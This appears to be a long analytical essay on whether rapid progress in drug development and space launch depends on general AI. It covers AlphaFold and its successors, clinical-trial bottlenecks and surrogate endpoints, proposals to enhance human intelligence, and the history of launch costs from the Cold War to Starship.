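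AlphaFold 3 was much less accurate on molecules unlike those in its training data, a serious weakness because new drugs often involve such molecules. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs, announced a successor called IsoDDE. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in a benchmark of unfamiliar molecules. It also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind, more accurately than the best physics-based methods and at a fraction of the cost. It can find places for a drug to bind from the protein's sequence alone.

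Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026. It reported good results in preclinical work (laboratory and animal studies) on drugs for cancer and immune disorders (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Five years after Hassabis founded it, the company was still preparing its first human trials. A drug that entered trials in 2027 and passed every phase would finish between 2029 and 2034, based on the usual length of each phase. Specialised AI has clearly improved drug design, but no patient has yet benefited from one of Isomorphic's drugs.

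### Building the tools and holding back general AI

Some people want governments to encourage specialised AI and restrict general AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes stopping AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of the three, which he calls "Tool AI". Governments would cap the computing power used to train or run any AI system. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would have legal protection, so investment would move towards tools.

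In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that medicine already has human geniuses and should give them better tools. He admits that without general AI "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", and accepts that this delay matters, but denies that faster progress justifies the danger. If humanity waits until general AI is safe, he writes, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That is roughly true of a ten-year wait, in which about 620 million people, or 7 to 8 percent of the world's population, would die at a rate of 170,000 a day. The claim fails for a 40-year wait, because that is as long as the average person has left to live.

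A related proposal is to speed up ageing research so that people feel less need to rush to build superhuman AI. As in Bostrom's models, better medicine would give people more to lose from a failed launch of such an AI and less to gain from a successful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to build it, use similar reasoning in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if human researchers were advancing medicine very fast, there would be much less reason to take the risk.

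One supporter of the proposal, who was going into longevity medicine partly because of it, listed its weaknesses. It is useless if general AI arrives within about ten years. Nobody has shown that the people building AI want longer lives more than money or the thrill of discovery. Success might even encourage them, by showing that ageing can be beaten and making them impatient to beat it completely. Confidently expecting the treatments could be enough, even before they arrive, but ageing research is slow to produce convincing evidence.

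### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares would develop biotechnology before advanced AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the book's website, they propose shutting down the leading AI companies first. Scientists would then try to raise some people's intelligence a step or two beyond Einstein's, and these people would have years or decades to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

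Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right, much as alchemists couldn't tell that they were nowhere near making gold. Researchers could ask an AI for the solution, but an AI clever enough to find it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have ordinary human motives and might be better at noticing when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI aimed carefully at biotechnology might speed up enhancement. They are very unsure that the plan would work and want others tried too.

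*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives a short argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce the risk of human extinction. Its premises are that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent species might never have invented dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid this objection because they propose stopping AI development before enhancing anyone.

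*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) opposes putting biotechnology first and argues that enhanced humans would probably be harder to align than AI. The enhanced humans it describes are something like a new species, with IQs of 300 or more after repeated rounds of embryo selection. Yudkowsky and Soares want much smaller and slower enhancement, though they agree that people could reasonably fear a grab for power.

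Time is a bigger difficulty. According to a comment on *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a forum post from March 2026, an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, and general AI might arrive within 15. One reply, in an essay titled *FAQ*, is that nobody has good grounds to be more than 80 percent sure of general AI within 15 years. But even if the chance were 50 percent, the enhanced researchers would be as likely as not to arrive too late. Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan cannot run alongside an AI race. It needs either a halt that lasts a generation or methods that work on adults. It also needs genetics to advance, without help from general AI, far beyond choosing among five embryos, and whether it can is part of what the two sides dispute.

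### Too little data

AlphaFold had unusually good data. The Protein Data Bank held many thousands of structures in a standard form, and a computer could compare each one with a prediction atom by atom. Genome sequencing had supplied billions of related sequences. But Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlphaFold's predictions also need updating. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with newer records of the proteins' sequences.

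Ageing research has no such archive. To predict what will make an old body healthier, a system would need records of many old people, what doctors did to each one, and what happened afterwards. Doctors can't give people random compounds to find out what they do, or keep taking samples of someone's heart. Engineers can train a self-driving car partly in a simulator because they understand the physics of driving, but nobody can yet simulate a human body. Even when training AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues saw some of the model's abilities peak early and then decline, most likely because there were too few examples to learn from.

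Researchers can collect more data from mice, cells and small lab-grown tissues, and much more cheaply than before, but they still have to find out whether what works in a mouse works in a person. Amodei's virtual biologist would lack the same data and would have to run experiments to get it. Human biologists with good tools can run those experiments too, though more slowly. The lack of data is therefore a reason to expect specialised AI to progress unevenly, with work on proteins far ahead of work on whole bodies. It supports the AI-first claim only if human laboratories are too slow at filling the gaps.

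### Where specialised AI ends

AlphaFold 3 beat most of the narrower programs it could replace, so broader models seem to do better even within chemistry. But it is no more able than AlphaFold 2 to do unrelated tasks such as writing a book. Isomorphic Labs' newer work is harder to classify because it combines the company's specialised models with AI agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". If an agent like this chose the protein, ran the models and decided what to try next, it would be doing the work that people who argue for specialised AI expect human scientists to do.

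Aguirre expects people to combine systems in this way. In *Engineering the future* he describes a composite system in which no single part comes close to general AI but the whole is highly general and highly capable. People would be able to monitor the parts and would make the important decisions. But a company whose scientists were slowing the system down would be tempted to let it make more of those decisions, and an inspector might struggle to tell when people were no longer in control. A cap on computing power is easier to enforce. It could stop the largest general models without affecting something like AlphaFold, which needs far less computing.

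Aguirre's limits are also looser than the phrase "specialised AI" suggests. In his conclusion, he would cap AI's general capability at "approximately human level". An AI at that level might well count as general AI, even if people supervised it closely. If medicine advanced quickly under his rules, that would be good evidence that fast progress doesn't require superintelligence, but the progress might still have depended on general AI.

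## The case that trials, rules and money set the pace

The choice between specialised and general AI matters much less if neither can shorten the steps that take longest. Several people who work on drug development think this is the case in medicine. They think biologists have plenty of ideas for drugs but lack a fast and affordable way to find out which ones work in people. The argument is mainly about medicine, since companies can sell rocket launches without first following patients for years.

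### A drug's chances and a trial's length

In an interview in early 2026, Amodei guessed that as AI designs better drugs, clinical trials will become much faster and might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he had conflated the chance that a drug entering trials will prove safe and effective, now about 10 percent, with how long the trial takes. Better design raises a drug's chances. The length of the trial depends on how quickly hospitals recruit patients, how long it takes to satisfy the regulator, and how long it takes to see whether treatment has affected the disease. These are much the same for good and bad drugs.

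Teslo compares medicine to housing in London. Builders have known for centuries how to put up homes, but homes are scarce because planning rules and objecting neighbours block construction. An architect with AI could draw better floor plans but would still need permission to build.

Teslo doubts that, without many more human trials, AI can become almost certain that a drug will work, which would make the drug's own trial a formality. Drug-design models learn mostly from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Small early trials are the best source of human data, since large late ones mostly confirm what the early ones suggested. She adds that even an excellent drug must show a benefit on an outcome that regulators accept, which may take years to appear in a chronic disease.

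### A good rat and an expensive trial

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss very like the human kind, and a drug that works in these rats usually works in women. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials, compared with an average of about 57.8 percent across all diseases. The disease is also common, yet Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development. The think tank Institute for Progress, in its series *Proxy Praxis*, names two as the most advanced, and one of those was still in phase 2.

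She blames the trials. Even among women at high risk, few break a bone in a given year, and many fractures depend as much on a fall as on the drug. A phase 3 trial therefore enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

Bone density is much cheaper to measure. The Institute for Progress estimates that a trial using it would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. These figures let us compare Teslo's two variables. At $500 million a trial and a success rate of 83.7 percent, companies spend about $600 million on phase 3 for each drug that succeeds. If AI predicted every result perfectly, so that no trial failed, that cost would fall to $500 million. Measuring bone density instead, at the current failure rate, would cut it to about $120 million.

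On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted hip bone density as a substitute for fractures in phase 3 trials (FDA, 2025). Companies must measure the change in density after 24 months, so the Institute's estimate of trials shorter than 18 months looks too optimistic. Some fracture trials already take only two years, so the new measure saves a modest amount of time and mainly reduces cost.

Getting this agreement took 12 years, although doctors had measured bone density routinely since the 1980s and nobody had to run a new trial. A group of academics began the work in 2013, while also teaching and treating patients. They spent about five years finding and pooling the records of more than 150,000 people from 50 trials, which belonged to different companies and universities. The FDA's process took another seven years. The whole effort cost roughly $2 million, less than half a percent of what one fracture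 trial costs.

Companies probably had other reasons to stay away besides high trial costs. Doctors treat fewer than 15 percent of patients who have already had a fracture, and the newest drug, approved in 2019, sold poorly because it was expensive, had to be injected and carried a warning about heart risks. A company might reasonably doubt that it could sell another one. The FDA's decision will help show which reason mattered most. If it was trial costs, new osteoporosis drugs should start entering trials within a few years.

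### Twelve years, seven of them in people

Suppose a project lasts 12 years, with 5 years of work before the first human trial begins and 7 years after that. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, that part takes six months and the whole project takes 7.5 years. Even if AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 7 years, so faster laboratory work can make it at most about 1.7 times as fast.

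If the trials also take half as long, the project takes 4 years, a third of the original time. Once the laboratory work is down to six months, speeding it up further can save six months at most, while halving the trials saves three and a half years.

AI would still be worth having. On the same numbers, speeding up the first part alone saves 4.5 years, a year more than halving the trials alone. But a tenfold speed-up may be optimistic even in the laboratory. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, according to the Asimov Press essay on Amodei's forecast, and human cells divide only about once a day.

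The example also applies to the comparative reading of the AI-first claim, that waiting for an artificial scientist would be quicker than relying on human scientists. Human researchers would finish the project in 12 years, while the artificial scientist would take 7.5 years once it arrived. Waiting would therefore be quicker only if it arrived within 4.5 years. Shorter trials would not change that figure, because they would save both the same amount of time.

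### Many projects at once

Amodei answers the objection that trials impose a fixed delay by arguing that many projects can go through trials at the same time, so more can finish each year even if each takes just as long. If companies started ten of the hypothetical projects every year instead of one, ten would finish every year once the first group had come through. The first medicine would still arrive no sooner than 7.5 years from now, but people with ten different diseases might each get one.

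Running projects in parallel works well as long as there are enough patients and money. Ten fracture trials at once would need 100,000 to 160,000 volunteers and $5 billion to $10 billion. Running projects in parallel also helps less when one depends on the results of another. Suppose a disease needs three rounds of drugs, each designed from the results of the last. At present speeds, that takes 36 years. If laboratory work were ten times as fast, it would take 22.5 years, and if trials also took half as long, it would take 12.

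Standard statistics support Amodei's other point, that trials are large because most drugs barely work. Suppose 4 percent of untreated women break a bone within three years, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of significance. They would need about 10,600 women to test a drug that prevents a quarter of the fractures, but only about 840 for one that prevents three quarters. They could also test the stronger drug in one year with about 2,600 women, provided it worked from the first day. A big enough effect can therefore make a trial shorter as well as smaller, which Teslo understates by treating size and length separately.

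Partly effective drugs make their successors harder to test. If the standard drug already halves the fracture rate, and a new one prevents a quarter of the fractures that remain, a trial comparing them needs about 21,600 women. Mary Bouxsein, who later helped found the bone density project, warned in 2008 that this was already happening.

Small, short trials are also bad at finding rare harms. Merck's 12-year programme for its osteoporosis drug odanacatib included more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but a later analysis found more strokes among the women who took it. Merck abandoned the drug after spending about $1.6 billion in today's money. A trial of 840 women might easily have missed the increase in strokes.

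### Why investors avoid slow diseases

A slow trial can also stop a project from starting. A company usually files its patent soon after it discovers a drug, and a US patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each year in trials leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Investors value money less the longer they have to wait for it. The table applies both effects to the invented project. It assumes that the company files at the start, earns $1 billion a year from approval until the patent expires, and discounts future money by 10 percent a year. It ignores the cost of development and the extension of up to five years that US law allows some drugs.

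| Case | Years to approval | Patent years left | Value of the sales at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 8 | $1.7 billion |
| Trials halved | 8.5 | 11.5 | $3.0 billion |
| Laboratory work ten times as fast | 7.5 | 12.5 | $3.4 billion |
| Both | 4 | 16 | $5.3 billion |

A drug with the same yearly sales is worth three times as much if it reaches the market in 4 years instead of 12. Faster laboratory work helps here only if companies still file their patents at the beginning. If a disease takes 20 years to develop, a drug for it might have no patent left by the time it goes on sale.

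Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in cancer. They describe two prostate cancer trials whose results appeared in 2011. A private company funded a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced disease. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded a trial of a treatment for early disease, which took 18 years because the patients lived much longer. The economists found the same pattern across cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, just over 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

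Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancer gets less research because it offers fewer scientific openings. They looked at cancers for which regulators let companies test some drugs with surrogate endpoints, so that trials need not last longer when patients live longer. Among these cancers, research did not fall as survival times rose. Patients seem to have benefited too. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the work, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival between 1973 and 2003 improved for both the more and the less deadly leukaemias and lymphomas (cancers of the blood and immune system), while the gains for other cancers were mostly in the deadliest kinds.

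Teslo cites a simpler comparison from the same study, in which blood cancers received 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. The overview essay of the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) adds that the FDA relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in solid tumours, and that each year cut from the time to market raised research investment by 7 to 23 percent. If that effect compounds, taking 3.5 years off the trials would raise investment by roughly 27 to 106 percent. The 112 percent figure is weaker evidence than the test within surrogate cancers, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how much more easily doctors can sample blood than a lung tumour.

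Money could hold medicine back on a much larger scale too. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the main obstacle to transformative new medicine is a world economy too small to support it. They wrote this for the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so the conclusion suits their business. If they are right, an AI that did ordinary jobs and made everyone richer would help medicine more than one that designed drugs. They agree with Teslo that drug design is not the main obstacle, but their argument could easily support the AI-first claim.

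### Which drugs deserve a trial

Jack Scannell, the biotechnologist who compared old and new antibiotic research, is best known for Eroom's law, named by spelling "Moore" backwards. In 2012 he described how the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing one new drug to market had doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s, as Teslo explains in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*. At that rate the cost rises 128-fold in 63 years. Over the same decades biologists learned to read genomes and companies learned to test compounds by the million, so better science and faster screening have not been enough to make drugs cheaper.

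Scannell's explanation relies on predictive validity, meaning how well a test done before human trials predicts what a drug will do in patients. A simple model shows why it matters so much. Suppose the true quality of possible drugs follows a bell curve, researchers score N of them with a test whose correlation with true quality is r, and they pick the top scorer. Then

expected quality of the chosen drug = r × m(N)

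where m(N) is how far above average the best of N drugs usually is, in standard deviations. For 100 drugs m is about 2.5, and for a million it is about 4.9. A test with r = 0.8 and only 100 drugs gives an expected quality of 2.0. A test with r = 0.4 and a million drugs gives 1.9. Doubling the accuracy of the test is worth slightly more than having ten thousand times as many candidates.

An AI that better predicts what molecules do in people will therefore help more than one that only proposes more molecules. But accurate prediction alone is not enough. In osteoporosis, the rat test was very accurate, and companies still left the field.

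Anna Greka (2026), a physician and cell biologist at Harvard, argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that the main obstacle is instead finding the right target, the molecule in the cell that a drug should act on. She thinks AI is already improving both drug design and trials. Her team spent more than five years finding the target for an inherited kidney disease. With AlphaFold's help, they then found a promising drug unusually quickly. She wants to collect enough data on diseased cells to train an AI that predicts how any cell will respond to a change.

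Greka's account explains why most drugs fail, and Teslo's explains why even successful ones take so long, so both can be right. Which problem matters more depends on the disease. Faster trials don't help with a rare genetic disease that has no known target, because there is no drug to test. Companies had good osteoporosis drugs to test but could not afford the trials.

Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen discuss a longer list of bottlenecks in their podcast *Will AI solve medicine?* They follow a medicine from discovery through animal models, tests of efficacy and safety, and manufacturing and healthcare, then turn to research funding and public trust. They expect AI to speed up some of these steps and biology, data and economics to limit its effect on others. Trefethen also wrote a 2025 series of posts that opens with *What does AI progress mean for medical progress?* The titles of two posts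 in the series sum up his position that AI "will not suddenly lead to" a cure for Alzheimer's disease but "could help lead to" one.

### What reformers would change

People who hold this view want reforms that could start without any new AI. Teslo would begin with small early trials. She says most of these can go ahead in Australia once an ethics committee of doctors and scientists approves them. The researchers notify the national regulator, which can inspect a study or stop it but does not repeat the scientific review. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plans first. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, which is weak evidence for the size of the difference.

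The FDA's initial review takes only 30 days, so a large time saving would have to come mostly from lighter preparation. The change also wouldn't shorten phase 3, which takes years. Its main benefit would be to give researchers, and the AI models that learn from their results, more human data sooner.

Late trials need different remedies. Meri Beckwith says in the podcast *How not to waste a billion dollars* that a typical trial might spread 500 patients over 300 sites, so staff at each site learn the procedure for one or two people. In *Why clinical trials are inefficient*, the blogger learninghealthadam compares trials to NASA's old one-off projects, because researchers design each one from scratch and try to get everything right the first time, while SpaceX builds, tests and improves. A standing network of hospitals that ran one trial after another would avoid much of the waste.

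Reformers also want more surrogate endpoints. Any company can use a surrogate once the FDA has accepted it, so no company has much reason to pay for the research needed to validate one. Governments could pay instead, and could make companies share old trial data. Budish and colleagues also consider subsidizing slow research and starting a drug's patent term when it goes on sale. The later start would not help if companies avoid slow research because their managers are impatient.

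A bad surrogate can do a lot of harm. In an earlier trial, fluoride made bones denser but also brittle, so it did not prevent fractures. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared the protein amyloid from the brain, although several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The drug cost $56,000 a year and later left the market. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12 percent of randomised trials in blood cancers, which attract so much investment, used survival as their main outcome, compared with 35 percent for solid tumours. Some of the extra money may therefore have gone into drugs that improve a measurement without lengthening lives.

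### Whether AI could remove the barriers itself

All of this assumes that AI designs drugs and leaves the trials to people. A reader replying to Teslo on the Asimov Press site thought this assumption missed what Amodei has in mind. The mathematician John von Neumann never discovered a drug, the reader wrote, but he helped invent the digital computer, which has helped people discover many. General AI might likewise build simulations of the body, or grow human organs in the laboratory, that replace much of today's testing. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around such limits over time, including by improving the trial system and helping create places with less bureaucracy around trials.

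The bone density project gives this objection some support. One of its leaders said that hiring more people to find and handle data would have made it faster. AI that could write to companies, work through legal agreements and clean up old records could have done that work. But it could not have forced a company to hand over its data, and the FDA might still have taken seven years.

Specialised AI is already used in trials too. In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan describes a company that uses records of past Alzheimer's patients to build an artificial comparison group, so that a new trial can recruit fewer people. His employer, Noetik, tries to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. About 95 percent of cancer drugs fail, and he would count a fall to 70 percent as success, which would mean six times as many working drugs from the same number of attempts. He says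 it is not obvious that any of this work has helped yet.

A better simulation or surrogate still needs data from people. Transformer, a publication about AI, calls the problem circular because AI could help to validate the biomarkers that would make trials faster, but the data to train it must first come from trials at their present speed. Old trials hold a great deal of unused data and early trials are fairly quick, so the problem is not fully circular. It is worst for ageing, which has few old trials to learn from.

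Regulators would also need a reason to trust the AI. In 2026 Amodei asked them to prepare for treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and not to be too sceptical of them. Developers could earn that trust by publishing predictions for trials already under way, which would provide the first evidence within a few years. If the predictions kept coming true, regulators could safely ask for smaller trials.

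## How fast launch has become cheaper, and why

Rocket engineers usually learn within minutes whether a launch has worked, while a drug company can wait years for the result of a trial. Launch is therefore the easiest of the three fields for testing the claim that fast progress has to wait for general AI, and its cost records go back to 1960.

### What a kilogram in orbit costs

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) presents the largest collection of launch costs so far, covering 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground) fell from $87,023 to $3,868 in 2024 dollars.

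The two economists use the "flyaway" cost, which is what a manufacturer spends to build one more rocket of an existing design, including factory overheads, tooling and quality checks. It leaves out the research and development behind the design. They also count the most each rocket could carry, whether or not it flew full. Both choices make the figure lower than what a satellite's owner typically pays. These choices suit a study of technology, but a company that has spent billions designing a rocket still has to earn the money back.

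Terzi and Nicoli find that the average cost falls by 21.2 percent each time the total payload launched since 1960 doubles. This percentage is the learning rate. After n doublings,

cost = starting cost × 0.788^n

The learning rate for solar panels is 20.2 percent, and for nineteenth-century steamship freight it was 15.5 percent. A learning rate measures how much costs fall each time total output doubles, so the fall per year also depends on how quickly output grows. Between 1975 and 2023, the price of solar panels fell by 99.8 percent while the cost of launch fell by only 85.3 percent, because the total output of solar panels doubled many more times. The trend in launch costs since 1960 is a fall of 2.9 percent a year, which halves them about every 24 years.

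The 21.2 percent reflects more than practice. Within one family of rockets, cost falls by only about 6 percent per doubling. Over the last three decades, more of the saving came from payloads moving to cheaper rockets than from falling costs within families. Before 1995, all of the saving came from such moves, and costs within families rose. People also launch more when launch is cheap, so some of the link between launches and cost may come from falling costs causing more launches.

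### The forecast for 2040

Terzi and Nicoli expect the cost to reach $1,569 a kilogram by 2030 and $273 by 2040, according to University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. The 21.2 percent rate can't produce those figures. Going from $3,868 to $273 at that rate takes

n = ln(273 / 3,868) / ln(0.788) ≈ 11.1

doublings, so the total payload ever launched would have to grow about 2,200-fold. The economists' central scenario has payload growing by 13.3 percent a year. At that pace, 11 doublings would take until the late 2080s.

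The forecast gets there by 2040 because it uses a much steeper learning rate, which the economists estimated from the years since 2010. A statistical test put the change in trend at 2010. In the forecast, yearly payload grows by a factor of 6.5, from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 to 32,000 in 2040. If the cumulative total grows by the same factor, it doubles 2.7 times, and each doubling has to cut the cost by about 62 percent to match the forecast. If the total grows by less, each doubling has to cut the cost by more. The table applies three learning rates to the same 2.7 doublings.

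| Learning rate | Where it comes from | Cost per kilogram in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2% | All launches, 1960 to 2025 | about $2,030 |
| 44% | Launches since the end of the Cold War | about $810 |
| about 62% | Implied by the forecast | $273 |

The tonnage is plausible. SpaceX could lift the 9,100 tonnes forecast for 2030 with 80 flights of Starship, its new, larger rocket. At the same load per flight, 32,000 tonnes would take about 280 flights. The company flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025. Payload has also grown by 31 percent a year since 2020, far faster than the scenario assumes.

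The learning rate is much more doubtful. It comes from 15 years in which one company introduced one very cheap rocket and then flew it far more often than anyone had flown a rocket before. Extending that rate to 2040 assumes that Starship, or some rival, will do the same again. Terzi and Nicoli did test their method by forecasting the next ten years as if it were 2015, and concluded that it was more likely to underestimate the fall in costs than to exaggerate it. But even their most cautious projection for payload, a 75 percent fall by 2040 to about $970, relies on the same steep learning rate.

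### What ended the plateau

The long-run average includes about two decades in which launch got almost no cheaper. In Terzi and Nicoli's data, the cost fell to around $20,000 a kilogram during the race to the Moon, then stayed there or slightly above until the early 1990s. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a history by a NASA engineer, describes a longer plateau and a more sudden end to it. It gives an average of $18,500 a kilogram for 1970 to 2000, in 2018 dollars, and $2,700 for Falcon 9, which arrived in 2010.

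The two accounts differ mainly because Jones plots each rocket at the date of its first flight, whereas Terzi and Nicoli average over everything that flew in a given year. Their curve therefore falls gradually as payloads move to the new rocket. Jones's figure also slightly understates Falcon 9's price per kilogram. He divides the advertised price by the rocket's maximum payload, but the rocket lifts less when its booster (the large first stage) has to save fuel for landing.

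Governments kept launching throughout the plateau, so a lack of practice can't explain it. Jones mostly blames institutions. American rockets were developed from missiles, whose designers cared more about performance than cost. The main customer was the government, which wanted reliability and put little pressure on prices. Under the usual "cost-plus" contract, it paid a company's expenses plus a fee, so the company had little reason to spend less. In 2006 the two big American launch companies combined their rocket businesses as the United Launch Alliance. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) call this deal a "merger-to-monopoly" in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*.

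The space shuttle shows that reusing a spacecraft doesn't automatically save money. Refitting the shuttles between flights was expensive, and launch operations needed about 11,000 people. Shuttle launches cost $61,700 a kilogram, more than three times the average for the period.

NASA got better results when it switched to paying fixed sums. It did this with SpaceX under a commercial cargo programme, which let the company keep whatever it saved. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing Falcon 9 through traditional contracting would cost $1,383 million. SpaceX did it for an estimated $443 million. The company made most of the parts itself because it estimated that subcontractors would charge three to five times as much. It put nine identical engines on the booster instead of designing several kinds. Its young staff also worked a lot of unpaid overtime, which other companies may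 find harder to copy.

Frequent flights then spread the fixed costs over more launches. If, hypothetically, a launch site and its staff cost $1 billion a year, that comes to $100 million per flight with ten flights a year, and $10 million per flight with 100.

Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet saved any money, though he expected it might halve the cost. The fall from $18,500 to $2,700 therefore came from simpler design, cheaper manufacturing and better contracts. It was complete before any language model could write useful code, so for launch it refutes the strongest reading of the AI-first claim, that fast progress is impossible without general AI. The fall also meets the test of being clearly faster than progress in the field's earlier decades, when the cost barely moved.

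### Landing a booster

Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Jones quotes the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, as saying refitting that booster cost "substantially less than half" as much as building a new one. By 2020 most Falcon 9 flights used a booster that had flown before. The upper stage, which carries the satellites the rest of the way, still burns up after each flight.

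Landing a booster needed good software. Even at its lowest setting, a Falcon 9 landing engine pushes up with more force than a nearly empty booster weighs, so the booster can't hover. It has to reach zero speed just as it touches the ground. As it falls, a computer must find a path to the landing spot that respects the engine's limits and the remaining fuel, and find a new one when the wind pushes the booster off course.

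SpaceX used convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics for finding the best choice under certain kinds of constraint. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a computer can find it quickly and reliably. Landing a rocket is not convex at first sight. If T is the thrust, the engine requires

T_min ≤ |T| ≤ T_max

The allowed thrusts form a shell with a hole in the middle, because a running engine can't push more gently than T_min. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who were working on Mars landings in the 2000s, removed the hole by adding a variable, Γ, and requiring instead that

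|T| ≤ Γ and T_min ≤ Γ ≤ T_max

with the fuel burned depending on Γ. The new problem seems to permit thrusts that the engine can't produce. But the engineers proved that, under mild conditions, the best solution always has |T| equal to Γ, so it obeys the original limits too. Lars Blackmore, one of those engineers, later led the team that worked on landing Falcon 9.

A small flight computer can solve such a problem in a fraction of a second. The program doesn't learn and can't do any other kind of work, so it is a long way even from AlphaFold, let alone general AI. Like the flight computers in unstable fighter aircraft, it works because engineers know how the machine will respond.

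### Starship

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to reuse the whole rocket. It is designed to carry more than 100 tonnes, and a launch tower is supposed to catch both stages with mechanical arms so that they can fly again soon. The table compares its progress with Falcon 9's.

| Step | Falcon 9 | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the full rocket | June 2010 | April 2023 |
| First time in orbit | June 2010 | September 2026 |
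| First booster recovered | December 2015 | October 2024 |
| First booster flown again | March 2017 | May 2025 |
| First upper stage recovered from orbit and caught or landed | Never | November 2026 |
| First upper stage flown again | Never | Not yet |

The first 13 Starship flights stayed below orbit on purpose. On the 14th, on 28 September 2026, one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX announced that it would give up on reaching orbit. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) recounts that controllers then decided the other engines were healthy enough to reach orbit. A 19-second burn put the ship into orbit about 275 kilometres up, where it released 26 Starlink satellites. SpaceX ended the mission after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

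Flight 15 took off on 13 November with 26 more satellites. The ship orbited the Earth 14 times, and the tower caught it the next day, according to Smith (2026) in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*. The booster was supposed to return to the tower too, but it diverted to the sea. On 7 December, Lausson (2026) reported in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that SpaceX was aiming to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest. That would be 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap so far.

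SpaceX has not yet reflown either stage of Starship quickly. It has reused boosters only twice and has never reused an upper stage (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). Musk hopes for full reuse with short gaps between flights in 2027. He also wants 10,000 launches a year by 2030, about 60 times as many as Falcon 9 made in 2025.

Musk's cost forecasts call for caution. In 2016, according to Jones, he expected launch to cost $10 a pound by 2025, or about $22 a kilogram. Falcon Heavy, which is essentially three Falcon 9 boosters side by side, is the cheapest rocket in Jones's comparison, and it still costs more than 60 times that. Terzi and Nicoli quote an estimate of about $1,000 a kilogram for Starship when it enters service, and perhaps under $500 a few years later. *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, by Zou and Burch, reports a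 more ambitious claim from SpaceX's 2026 S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It said Starship could cut the historical cost by 99 percent or more. A 99 percent cut would bring the cost to about $185 a kilogram. Nobody can check these Starship figures until SpaceX has flown the same ship several times and knows what each refit costs.

### How long the money takes to come back

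The payback lag in launch depends on when we start counting. SpaceX first reused a booster only 15 months after first landing one. But Jones still saw no savings more than two years after that landing, and reuse became routine about ten years after Falcon 9 first flew. Starship's lag is longer. Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* describes its first orbital flight as the end of "a decade of development", and full reuse will come in 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX will therefore have waited at least 11 years for a return on the money it spent at the start. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier for drugs, each of those early dollars has to bring back about $2.85 to break even.

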